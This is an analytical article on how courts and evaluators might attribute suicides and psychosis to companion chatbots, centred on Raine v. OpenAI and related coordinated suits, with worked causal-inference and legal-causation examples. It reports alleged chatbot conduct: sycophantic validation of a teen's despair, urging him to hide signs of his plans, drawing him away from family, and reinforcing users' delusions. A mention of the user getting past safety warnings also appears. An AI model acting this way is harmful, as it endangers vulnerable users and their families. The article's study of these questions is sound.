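# Attributing harm to a companion chatbot: the final reply and months of earlier conversation

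## What the lawsuits dispute and the terms needed to follow them

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that. Some are commercial apps that play an invented character. Others are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people confide in, and most of the evidence so far concerns these. Since October 2024, families and former users have sued chatbot makers in American courts over suicides, a killing and psychotic episodes that followed weeks or months of conversation. A court or safety evaluator judging such a case has to decide how much of the harm came from the chatbot's last reply, how much from the relationship before it, and how much from neither.

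### Raine v. OpenAI

In Raine v. OpenAI, both sides rely on the same chat log, the stored record of a user's messages and the chatbot's replies across all conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

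Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Adam's parents, alleges that ChatGPT's role in his life changed gradually. Adam began using it in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety, numbness and feeling that life had no meaning, and the lawyers allege that it validated whatever he expressed and kept him talking. When he wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of himself that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still there. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep the sign hidden. The lawyers allege that in their last conversation, in the early hours of 11 April, ChatGPT answered practical questions about his preparations and, in the final exchange, told him that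 it would not call his wish to die irrational.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy and argued that a "full reading" of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to the lawyers, Adam had told the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life and been ignored. The Decoder reported that the lawyers also blamed misuse, saying that Adam disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

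Each side accuses the other of reading the chats selectively. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint included "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. An update of 17 December adds that the family chose to keep only some of them sealed.

Much of what the two sides assert could be true together, because a log of thousands of messages could contain both a hundred referrals to a crisis line and the passages that the parents quote. The parents' side does not seem to deny the referrals altogether. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) summarizes the original complaint as describing a chatbot that sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. A count of the referrals doesn't show when they came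 or what the replies around them contained, and it is unclear from a handful of quoted passages how typical they were.

The claim about earlier risk also relies on what Adam typed to ChatGPT, at least in the parts of the filing that reporters quoted, so some of the evidence for a cause outside the chatbot comes from the chat log. His isolation is just as ambiguous. OpenAI cites his unanswered cries for help as separate from the product, while his parents allege that the product drew him away from the people who would have answered.

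### How months of conversation reach a single reply

The program at the core of a chatbot, a language model, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software usually picks a token by a weighted draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The earlier text that the software gives the model when it writes a reply, including any stored memory, is the context. Call it C. For a reply that consists of the tokens w1, w2, w3 and so on,

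P(reply | C) = P(w1 | C) × P(w2 | C, w1) × P(w3 | C, w1, w2) × …

Every factor depends on the context C, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions, stored memory if the product has it, the conversation so far and the user's newest message. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next turn, so the model builds later replies partly from its answers early in the conversation, whether those were careless, intimate or cautious. The same context can yield different replies on different runs because of the weighted draw.

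Chatting does not ordinarily change the model, whose internal settings stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A conversation in January can therefore affect a reply in April in only two ways. Text from the January conversation, or a note about it, may be in the model's context in April. Or the conversation may have changed the person, who now writes different messages. The second can happen even if the software has kept nothing from January.

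Stored memory extends the first route across conversations. A new conversation would otherwise start with no history, but the software saves notes about the user, or retrieves passages from old conversations, and puts them into the new context. Tech Policy Press, drawing on the parents' complaint, reported that ChatGPT's memory held Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". A model with that note in its context may well answer a despairing message differently from a model without it. Whether the answer is better or worse needs testing, because the note could make the model more cautious towards a minor or more intimate in tone.

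Memory is also selective, and every model can take only a limited amount of context. By the seventh month, the model's replies are based on whatever extracts the software supplied, which may cover a small part of what the user remembers.

The final reply is the chatbot's last message, or last few, before the harm; in Raine it would cover several messages from the last conversation. Cumulative influence is the combined effect of all earlier exchanges on the user's beliefs, feelings and acts. Drift is a gradual change, over many turns, in how the chatbot or the user behaves. Drift and cumulative influence can occur separately. A chatbot that gives the same warm, validating answer every night for half a year has not drifted, but it may still influence its user a great deal. Another chatbot's tone may change considerably with little effect on the user.

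Sycophancy, the fourth term, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the merits. One known cause is that developers adjust models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate agreement highly. The tendency can reinforce itself in a long conversation because a user's bleak statement and the chatbot's endorsement of it both stay in the context. The parents' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, with heightened sycophancy and persistent memory to foster dependence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In August 2025, Arshad reported, the company said its newer GPT-5 had made significant progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, and it promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. OpenAI in effect conceded that GPT-4o had room to improve on both, but not that either one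 harmed Adam.

A chatbot's replies may change over several months for reasons outside the conversation. Edelson PC allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. They add that Adam's use then rose, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. If the allegation about the rules is right, the chatbot was under different rules before and after that date, and someone reading the log could mistake the effect of the new rules for drift. The rise in use is weak evidence that the new rules drew him in, because a teenager whose condition was worsening for other reasons might also have written more.

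### The litigation in December 2026

Raine is now one of many cases. California's Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) brings similar suits from different counties before one judge. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father opposed it. Judge Murphy stayed all twelve cases, including any further challenge to the pleadings, until a coordination trial judge took over. Coordination spares the parties from arguing common issues repeatedly, but the claims remain separate, and each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to one person.

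MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs on 4 August, and that the litigation by then also named Microsoft. The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), published the same day, describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

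Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs, announced three newer suits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His lawyers allege that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, much less exposure than Adam Raine had. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are alive and allege psychosis after several months of manipulation. Their cases may have no meaningful final reply, because the alleged harm built up over time and was not an act at a particular hour.

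A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law and its stricter standards. The families answer that they are suing over design choices. A federal court in Florida accepted a similar argument in 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother's suit over her son's suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court treated the Character.AI chatbot as a product for her claims because they targeted specific design features. The ruling does not bind California courts.

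The dispute also affects which conversations a court considers when attributing harm. A claim about one harmful answer keeps the focus on the last night, while a claim about a design feature such as memory or sycophancy gives a court reason to examine the earlier months too, because it covers every conversation in which the feature operated.

A related wrongful death suit, proceeding separately in federal court, alleges that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause the suit in favour of the state cases, partly because the alleged harms differ. Like the two California orders, his ruling decided how the litigation would proceed and did not address causation.

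State governments have also sued OpenAI. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice as examples, and present sycophancy as a way of building dependence.

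In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version, though the states doubt that the current one is any less dangerous. Because the states are bringing consumer protection claims, their cases depend largely on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true. A state may be able to win without showing which reply, or which month, led to a particular death, an option the Raines do not have.

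### Three questions that get confused

Argument about these cases often slides between what caused the reply, what caused the act, and who is liable.

Within the software, a reply may depend on the model, its instructions, the stored memory, the earlier conversation, the newest message and randomness in word selection. An experimenter can test some of these influences by removing parts of the history and comparing the model's replies. Explaining why the model responds to its context as it does is harder. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers do not know at a precise level why a model chooses certain words over others.

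The chat log is only part of the evidence about what caused the act, which also depends on the rest of the user's life. Even if an experiment showed that months of earlier conversation made the final reply worse, the user might have decided to act before reading it. The earlier conversation could also have been decisive if the model would have sent the same reply to a new user, because those months had taught this user to trust what the chatbot wrote.

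Liability is a legal question that depends on duties, defences and a legal test of causation as well as on the facts. OpenAI's argument that Adam broke its terms of use mainly concerns liability, because a breach of terms is not evidence of whether the replies influenced him. The hundred referrals are evidence about what influenced Adam, because he read them, and about how much care the company took. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would remove the strict product liability claims but would not answer either causal question.

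## Stating the causal question before reading the log

An expert can't answer "How much did the last reply matter?" without first specifying the outcome, the unit of exposure and the comparison. Two experts who skip this step can agree on every message in a log and still reach opposite conclusions, because they are answering different questions. Specifying all three before anyone reads the log also helps, since an expert who has already seen the worst passages may pick whichever question suits them.

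### Outcome, exposure and comparison

The outcome may be a death, a death on a particular night, a suicide attempt or the start of a delusion. If a reply brought a suicide forward by a week, it caused a death on that night, but perhaps not a death that year. In the psychosis suits brought by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, an expert would first have to define the onset of the psychosis.

The exposure may be one reply, one session, the whole relationship or a design choice such as stored memory. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define the effects of several such exposures for political scientists who use chatbots in experiments. A message effect compares two possible replies to the same person after the same history. A conversation effect compares one entire exchange with another. A dosage effect compares total amounts of something during the conversation,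 such as the number of validating replies. A policy effect compares deploying one system with deploying another, where "policy" means the rule, including the model and its instructions, that turns each history into the next reply.

A claim about sycophancy or memory is a claim about the policy. If the rule change alleged in Raine happened, Adam was exposed to at least two policies.

The comparison may be silence, a safe reply, a safer model throughout, or no chatbot at all. A sympathetic reply that doesn't mention help could be worse than a good crisis response but better than silence. The case with no chatbot is the hardest to picture, because the user might have spent those months talking to a friend, to another company's chatbot or to nobody. In Raine, the hundred referrals are relevant mainly to whether Adam would have been better off without ChatGPT, and much less to whether a safer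 model would have answered him differently on the last night.

### An example with four risks

Imagine a large group of similar users who each talk to a chatbot for six months and then receive a final reply. The history is harmful if the chatbot kept validating the user's hopelessness, and otherwise safe. The final reply is also either harmful or safe. The outcome is serious self-harm within a day. The risks are invented:

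| | Safe final reply | Harmful final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Safe history | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful history | 3% | 12% |

After a harmful history, the harmful reply raises the risk from 3% to 12%. After a safe history, it raises the risk from 1% to 2%. One expert can therefore testify that the last reply added nine percentage points and another that it added one, and both will be right. The nine-point figure is relevant to whether a safe reply that night would have helped a user with this history. The one-point figure describes the reply's effect on someone without such a history, which is closer to what a single-turn evaluation measures, since that kind of test scores one reply to one prompt with no history. A reply that looks nearly harmless in such a test could do most of its damage after six months of conversation.

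The effect of the history also depends on the final reply. The history adds 2 points when the reply is safe and 10 when it is harmful. Alone, the history adds 2 points and a harmful reply adds 1, for a total of 3, but together they add 11. The other 8 points (12 − 3 − 2 + 1) arise only when both are present, which statisticians call an interaction. Anyone who wants to divide the 11 points between the history and the reply has to decide how to allocate those 8, and the four risks don't determine how.

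### Dividing the eleven points

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a common way to divide a joint result. The analyst adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds. With two factors there are two orders. If the history enters first, it adds 2 points and the reply then adds 9. If the reply enters first, it adds 1 point and the history then adds 10. The averages are 6 points for the history and 5 for the reply.

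The argument for this method is that no other additive division has all four properties that *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists. The shares add up to the whole. A factor that never contributes gets nothing, and factors that always contribute equally get equal shares. If the total is the sum of two separate results, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in those results. These are reasonable requirements for a fair division, but none of them refers to time, fault or what anyone could have prevented.

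Half of the Shapley average comes from an impossible order, in which the last reply comes before the history. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes an asymmetric version that keeps only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Here, that version gives the reply 9 points and lowers the history's share from 6 points to 2, although nothing about the users or the chatbot has changed. *Causal Shapley Values* also criticizes a widely used form of Shapley value for capturing only direct effects, which gives too little credit to a root cause that acts through later ones. Six months of conversation that made a harmful final reply more likely could be such a cause.

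Shapley shares are also a poor guide to what would happen if somebody removed a factor. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example X1 + 2·X2·X3, with every X equal to 1. Each factor gets the same share, yet changing X2 or X3 moves the result twice as far as changing X1. In the chatbot example, a safe final reply would have lowered the risk by nine points, not five, so an evaluator who writes that the reply "accounts for five of the eleven points" will probably mislead readers. For the same reason, *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which divides up one case's departure from a baseline, from a causal effect, which is the change in outcome when a factor changes.

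### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, quantify this as the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that both the factor and the harm occurred.

Take 100 users with a harmful history and a harmful final reply. Twelve come to harm. Had the same 100 received a safe final reply, three would have come to harm. If those three are among the twelve, the other nine came to harm only because of the reply, and 9/12 is 75%. Writing p1 for the risk with the factor, p0 for the risk without it, and RR for the relative risk p1/p0,

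PN = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − p0/p1 = 1 − 1/RR

For the reply, RR is 12/3 = 4 and PN is 75%. For the history, with the harmful reply held in place, RR is 12/2 = 6 and PN is 83%.

The two percentages add up to 158% because some people count towards both. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, sort people by what would happen to them under each combination of two exposures. The twelve users who came to harm could divide into one who would have come to harm in any case, two whose harm depended only on the harmful history, one whose harm depended only on the harmful reply, and eight whose harm depended on both. The reply was then necessary for nine of them (8 + 1) and the history for ten (8 + 2). Both totals include the eight people for whom the history and the reply were each but-for causes.

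The four risks do not fully determine this breakdown, because one user might have come to harm from either factor alone, in which case nine needed both. Luo and colleagues show that an analyst needs further information, such as data on a second outcome, to determine the size of each group. In their application to lung cancer patients who had smoked and worked with asbestos, they estimated that about 71% of cases needed both exposures.

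They then split responsibility for each joint case equally between the history and the reply. For the twelve users, that assigns six cases to the history, five to the reply and one to neither, the same as the Shapley split. The equal split is a convention, and someone who thought the last reply more blameworthy could assign it all eight joint cases. The split may matter less when one company is responsible for both the history and the reply. Comparing with a chatbot that was safe throughout gives an RR of 12 and a PN of 92%. The narrower figures become important if only one of the two was wrongful, or if different companies were responsible for them.

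The formula makes two assumptions, and both are doubtful for chatbots. One is that there is no confounding, meaning that the users who received harmful replies would have faced the same risk as the other users if they had received safe replies too. Suppose instead that they were already more ill, and 8% of them would have been harmed even after a safe reply. PN is then 1 − 8/12, or 33%, although the observed risks are still 12% and 3%.

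The other assumption is that the factor never prevents harm. A cold or alarming reply might lead a few users to close the app and call a friend. If the reply saved one of the three who would have come to harm after a safe reply, it must have harmed ten of the twelve, and PN is 83%. Tian and Pearl prove that without this assumption the formula gives only a lower limit, so with no confounding, the reply's PN could be from 75% to 100%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes a way to narrow such ranges using partial knowledge of the causal structure.

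Even a sound PN is an average over a group. If the log shows that a user had made a firm decision days before the final reply, that user belongs in a group with different risks, so the 75% no longer applies. PN also doesn't measure how dangerous a product is, because risks of 12 and 3 in a million would give the same 75%. Conversely, a factor can raise the average risk or benefit without explaining most of the cases that follow it. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which job training raised incomes, yet most trainees who went on to earn a lot would probably have done so without it.

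### When the history helps produce the reply

In a real conversation, the history affects the final reply through the model's context and the user's messages, though the two have been treated as independent up to this point. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a simulation in which researchers replaced a chatbot's first concerning reply with a safer one, and the next reply became less concerning too. The final reply is then a mediator, which means that some of the history's effect passes through it.

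Suppose the final reply is harmful for 60% of users with a harmful history and 10% of users with a safe one. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 3% = 8.4% after a harmful history and 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.1% after a safe one. The total effect of the history, which includes its effect on the reply, is therefore 7.3 percentage points. The direct effect, with the reply held fixed, is 2 points if the reply is always safe and 10 if it is always harmful, so a report of "the direct effect" is incomplete unless it states which reply was held fixed.

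The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele devised a way to divide a total effect into four parts, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas. With a safe reply as the reference, they come to:

| Part of the history's effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The history alone, with the reply held safe | 3 − 1 | 2.0 |
| The history combined with harmful replies that would have come anyway | 8 × 0.1 | 0.8 |
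| The history combined with harmful replies that it brought about | 8 × (0.6 − 0.1) | 4.0 |
| The extra harmful replies, without the combination | (2 − 1) × (0.6 − 0.1) | 0.5 |

The effects in the last two rows, which total 4.5 points, operate through the final reply. An expert who controls for the reply by looking only at users who received a safe one would attribute 2 points to the relationship and miss the other 5.3. Mediation also raises the history's PN. Most of the users who received a harmful reply after a harmful history would have received a safe one after a safe history, so their risk would have been close to 1%. This makes the history's PN about 90%, compared with 83% when the reply stays harmful.

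The weakness of this approach is that some of its quantities require an estimate of what would happen to a user with a harmful history who received the reply that a safe history would have produced. An evaluator can test how the reply depends on the history by replaying the log to the model, but cannot test the user's response in the same way. The standard calculation also assumes that the history does not change anything else that affects both the final reply and the harm. This assumption fails if the earlier conversations deepen the user's despair, which affects both.

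### Feedback between the user and the model

We can add despair to the example without changing the four risks. Suppose a harmful history raises the share of users in severe despair on the last evening from 10% to 50%. With a safe final reply, the risk is 5.5% for users in despair and 0.5% for the rest, whichever history they had. The overall risks are still 3% with the harmful history and 1% without it. Yet an analyst who compares only equally despairing users will find that the history made no difference. The comparison misses the effect because the history did its harm by causing despair, which the analyst held fixed.

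An analyst studying the final reply, by contrast, needs to adjust for the user's despair, because users in despair write messages that draw different replies and are at higher risk whatever they read. Despair must still be left free to vary when the question is about the history. Over months of conversation, this problem, which epidemiologists call time-varying confounding, recurs at every turn because each reply affects the user's state, which then affects the next reply.

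Holding despair fixed can also introduce what *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls collider bias. Among users in equal despair, those with a safe history are more likely to be in despair for another reason, such as illness or bereavement, which may carry its own risks. Comparing them with users who had harmful histories could make the harmful histories look safer than they were.

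Medicine has faced the same problem with treatments that change over time. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV care before 2016, when doctors started antiretroviral drugs only after a patient's CD4 immune cell count fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, which influenced later decisions. The epidemiologist James Robins developed the g-formula for such cases. *gfoRmula*, which describes software for applying it, notes that conventional regression cannot properly adjust for such feedback.

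The g-formula lets the intermediate state change as it would have under each course of treatment. In the chatbot example, the analyst first estimates how common despair would be after each kind of history, then estimates the risk at each level of despair, and finally combines the two:

Harmful history: 0.5 × 5.5% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 3%

Safe history: 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%

The two missing points reappear. But to do this with real data, an analyst would need records from many users of everything that affected both the later replies and the harm. A log shows a user's despair only as far as the user expressed it in messages, and it may contain nothing about a bereavement.

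A single log is even weaker evidence. Fresh and Shin point out that long histories are effectively unique, so there may be no comparable user who received a different reply at the same point. Harmful replies also differ from safe ones in several ways, such as warmth, length and content, so it is difficult to attribute harm to one feature. They suggest randomizing the reply at chosen turns. That could work for research on political persuasion, but nobody could ethically send harmful replies at random to people in crisis.

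Effects read straight from conversation logs can be misleading. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) studied conversations from a text-message crisis service and found that naive comparisons often overstated the effect of a counsellor's style. A counsellor may sound more positive with a client who is easier to help, so positive language can go with good outcomes even if it has no effect. Similarly, bleak chatbot replies could appear to cause harm because they went to users who were already in danger.

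In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate statistically the user's influence on the chatbot from the chatbot's influence on the user. They analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. Many of these people belonged to a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The researchers used a language model to mark whether each message endorsed a delusion, then tested whether earlier delusional messages from either side helped to predict later ones.

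A model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the user. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones.

These results make it harder to argue that chatbots merely echo their users. They do not establish causation, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, because something outside the log, such as the onset of mania, could drive both sides of the conversation. The influence of a single message faded quickly, with a half-life of about 0.5 to 2.5 turns. Any effect lasting months would have to come from repetition, or from changes in the person that this model does not measure.

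### Many small nudges

Treating the history as one block also hides the fact that a harmful history may consist of many replies that each did very little. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could become confident in an outlandish belief over a long conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. Neither preventing the chatbot from stating falsehoods nor warning the user about sycophancy removed the effect. The simulation shows that this process is possible, but not that it happened to any particular person.

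Suppose a user received 26 validating replies and any 15 would have been enough to cause the harm. Removing any one reply, including the last, leaves 25, so the harm still occurs. No single reply is therefore a but-for cause, and each has a probability of necessity (PN) of zero, even though removing all 26 would have prevented the harm. The Shapley value would assign each reply 1/26 of the harm.

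The number 26 comes from Warren v. Parkhurst, an old New York case discussed in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001). Twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek. Each discharge was trivial by itself, but the combined stench ruined the use of a property downstream. The court held that the owners had together caused the injury, though no one of them had caused it alone.

Wright's explanation is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to a result if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result and would not have been enough without it. Each of the 26 replies forms a sufficient set with 14 others, and those 14 would not be enough without it, so every reply contributed. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test is a special case that works only when there are no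 surplus causes. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, say that most scholars considered Wright's analysis an improvement on the classic account by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

The test also rules out events that come too late to be causes. If one fire burns down a house before a second fire reaches it, the second did not contribute, even though it would have destroyed the house a little later. Similarly, if a user acted before reading the chatbot's last message, that message was not a cause, however bad it was. The timestamps in the log might show which came first.

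Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, reach similar verdicts using equations that describe how events depend on one another. They ask whether the result would depend on an event under some altered circumstances, provided that the alteration does not interfere with the process that actually produced the result. If 11 of the 26 replies had been safe, exactly 15 unsafe ones would remain, and the harm would depend on each of them. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that the definition now has three versions and adopts the most recent, which is simpler to state and keeps other facts as they actually were. Under that version, any 12 of the replies together are a cause, since removing them leaves 14, and a single reply is only part of a cause.

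Both approaches are better than the but-for test at recognizing cumulative influence, but they are hard to apply to human decisions. No known number of validating replies is sufficient for self-harm, and the same conversation may leave most people unharmed. The NESS test also counts a slight contribution as a cause just as it does a large one. Wright intends this, because he regards the degree of responsibility as a separate question. An evaluator therefore cannot use the test to determine how much the last reply mattered.

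Halpern and Pearl add that an event may be a cause in one reasonable model of a case and not in another. A family's expert might include each of the chatbot's validating replies as a variable and treat the user's earlier illness as background, while the company's expert might do the reverse. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model better represents what happened. Each expert should therefore state which events the model includes, and why, before applying any definition of cause to the log.

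## Choosing the legal test of causation

A court applies the test of causation its own law prescribes, regardless of which definition the experts prefer. The test depends on where the family sues and what they claim. In California, where the coordinated cases against OpenAI are pending, plaintiffs must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The federal court that heard Garcia v. Character Technologies applied Florida law. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt. New European rules let a court presume causation in some circumstances.

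### Substantial factor and but-for cause

California judges explain the substantial-factor test to jurors with a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). Conduct is a substantial factor if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than "remote or trivial", but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. In most cases, this gives the same answer as the rest of the instruction.

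The optional sentence can matter a great deal to a defendant. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the company had evidence that the crash would have broken the plaintiff's ankles even without a defect in her car. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have told the jury that a defect is not a substantial factor if the injury would have happened without it. A chatbot company could ask for the same instruction if it had evidence that the user had firmly decided on suicide before the last conversation. The family would probably answer that the earlier conversations led to that decision. Whether that answer works depends on whether the family is suing over the last reply or the whole relationship.

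In Mitchell v. Gonzales (1991), the California Supreme Court disapproved a jury instruction that used the phrase "proximate cause". A 12-year-old had drowned in a lake, and the jury found that the defendants were negligent but that their negligence was not a proximate cause of the death. The court objected, among other things, that the phrase could lead jurors to focus on whatever was closest to the harm in time or space. Jurors in a chatbot case could easily make the same mistake, because the final reply is the part of the log closest to the harm.

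Under a related instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in causing the harm. Even if a jury accepted OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, his parents could win by proving that ChatGPT also made a real contribution to his death. OpenAI could still argue that he would have died without ChatGPT.

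The plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant. In the invented example with four risks, the final reply's 75% probability of necessity would meet this standard, but the 33% that remained after allowing for the users' illness would not. California courts do not demand a calculation, however. The Judicial Council of California quotes decisions that describe causation as a matter of "probability and common sense" but require expert testimony when the issue is beyond ordinary experience, as the effect of six months with a chatbot probably is.

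Both sides can find support in the word "substantial". A force that plays only an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part is not a substantial factor, which helps a company whose chatbot sent one careless message among thousands. But the California Supreme Court has warned defendants against using the word to escape liability for conduct that was clearly a but-for cause. It has also held that even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it does cause harm.

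The but-for sentence does not apply when several independent causes act at the same time and each would have been enough to cause the harm. In Major v. R.J. Reynolds (2017), a case about smoking and asbestos, the Court of Appeal extended this exception to cases with more than two causes, where some combinations of them would have been enough. The example of 26 validating replies, any 15 of which would have been enough, resembles such a case. But a family suing one company may not need the exception. If their claim covers all 26 replies, the but-for question is what would have happened without any of them. The exception is more useful when the user was also confiding in another company's chatbot.

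The word "remote" could mislead jurors in a case that covers many months. In Lopez v. Hillshire Brands (2019), an asbestos case, the Court of Appeal thought jurors might take it to mean remote in time and so discount exposures from many years before. A company could likewise encourage jurors to discount a January conversation because the death came in April. The plaintiff might then want the judge to explain that an early cause can still be substantial.

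### How far a message resembles a dose

Asbestos law is the most developed body of law on harm from many small exposures. A worker with cancer had often breathed fibres from a dozen manufacturers' products, and no doctor could tell whose fibres had started the tumour. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the trial judge had dealt with this by making the manufacturer prove that its product was not a cause. The California Supreme Court held that the burden stays on the plaintiff, but made it easier to meet.

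Under Rutherford, the plaintiff must first prove exposure to the defendant's product, and then show, to a reasonable medical probability, that this exposure was a substantial factor in contributing to the total dose of asbestos, and so to the risk of cancer. The plaintiff does not have to trace the tumour to particular fibres. The court told experts to consider how long, frequent, close and intense the exposure was, the properties of the product, and other possible causes such as smoking.

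Defendants emphasize that some exposures are too small to count. *Evidence Based Science In The Courtroom* (2021), a defence-side commentary in Mealey's Litigation Report, reads Rutherford as requiring a threshold that excludes insignificant doses. Several courts outside California have rejected the theory that any exposure is enough. In Borg-Warner v. Flores (2007), the Texas Supreme Court required evidence of the approximate dose from the defendant's product. In Betz v. Pneumo Abex (2012), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered it contradictory for an expert to say both that the disease depends on dose and that a single fibre is a substantial cause.

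California courts have been more receptive to such experts. In Davis v. Honeywell (2016), the California Court of Appeal upheld a verdict for a plaintiff whose expert had testified that every identified exposure contributed to the risk. The court regarded the theory as a matter of legitimate scientific dispute for the jury to resolve.

Plaintiffs in chatbot cases could draw on this law to argue that small, repeated acts of validation add up, and that they shouldn't have to identify which one was decisive. Rutherford's list also applies fairly well to chatbots. An expert could report how many months the user talked to the chatbot, how often, how many replies were harmful, how serious they were and how close they came to the act.

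The comparison with asbestos has three weaknesses. Asbestos fibres can stay in the lungs for decades, whereas Mehta and colleagues found that the statistical influence of a single chatbot message faded within a few turns. Unlike asbestos fibres, messages can also counteract each other. For example, a referral to a crisis line may undo some of the effect of an earlier reply. Exposure is also harder to separate from illness, because worsening depression can itself lead to more use and worse replies, while developing cancer did not cause shipyard workers to breathe in more dust.

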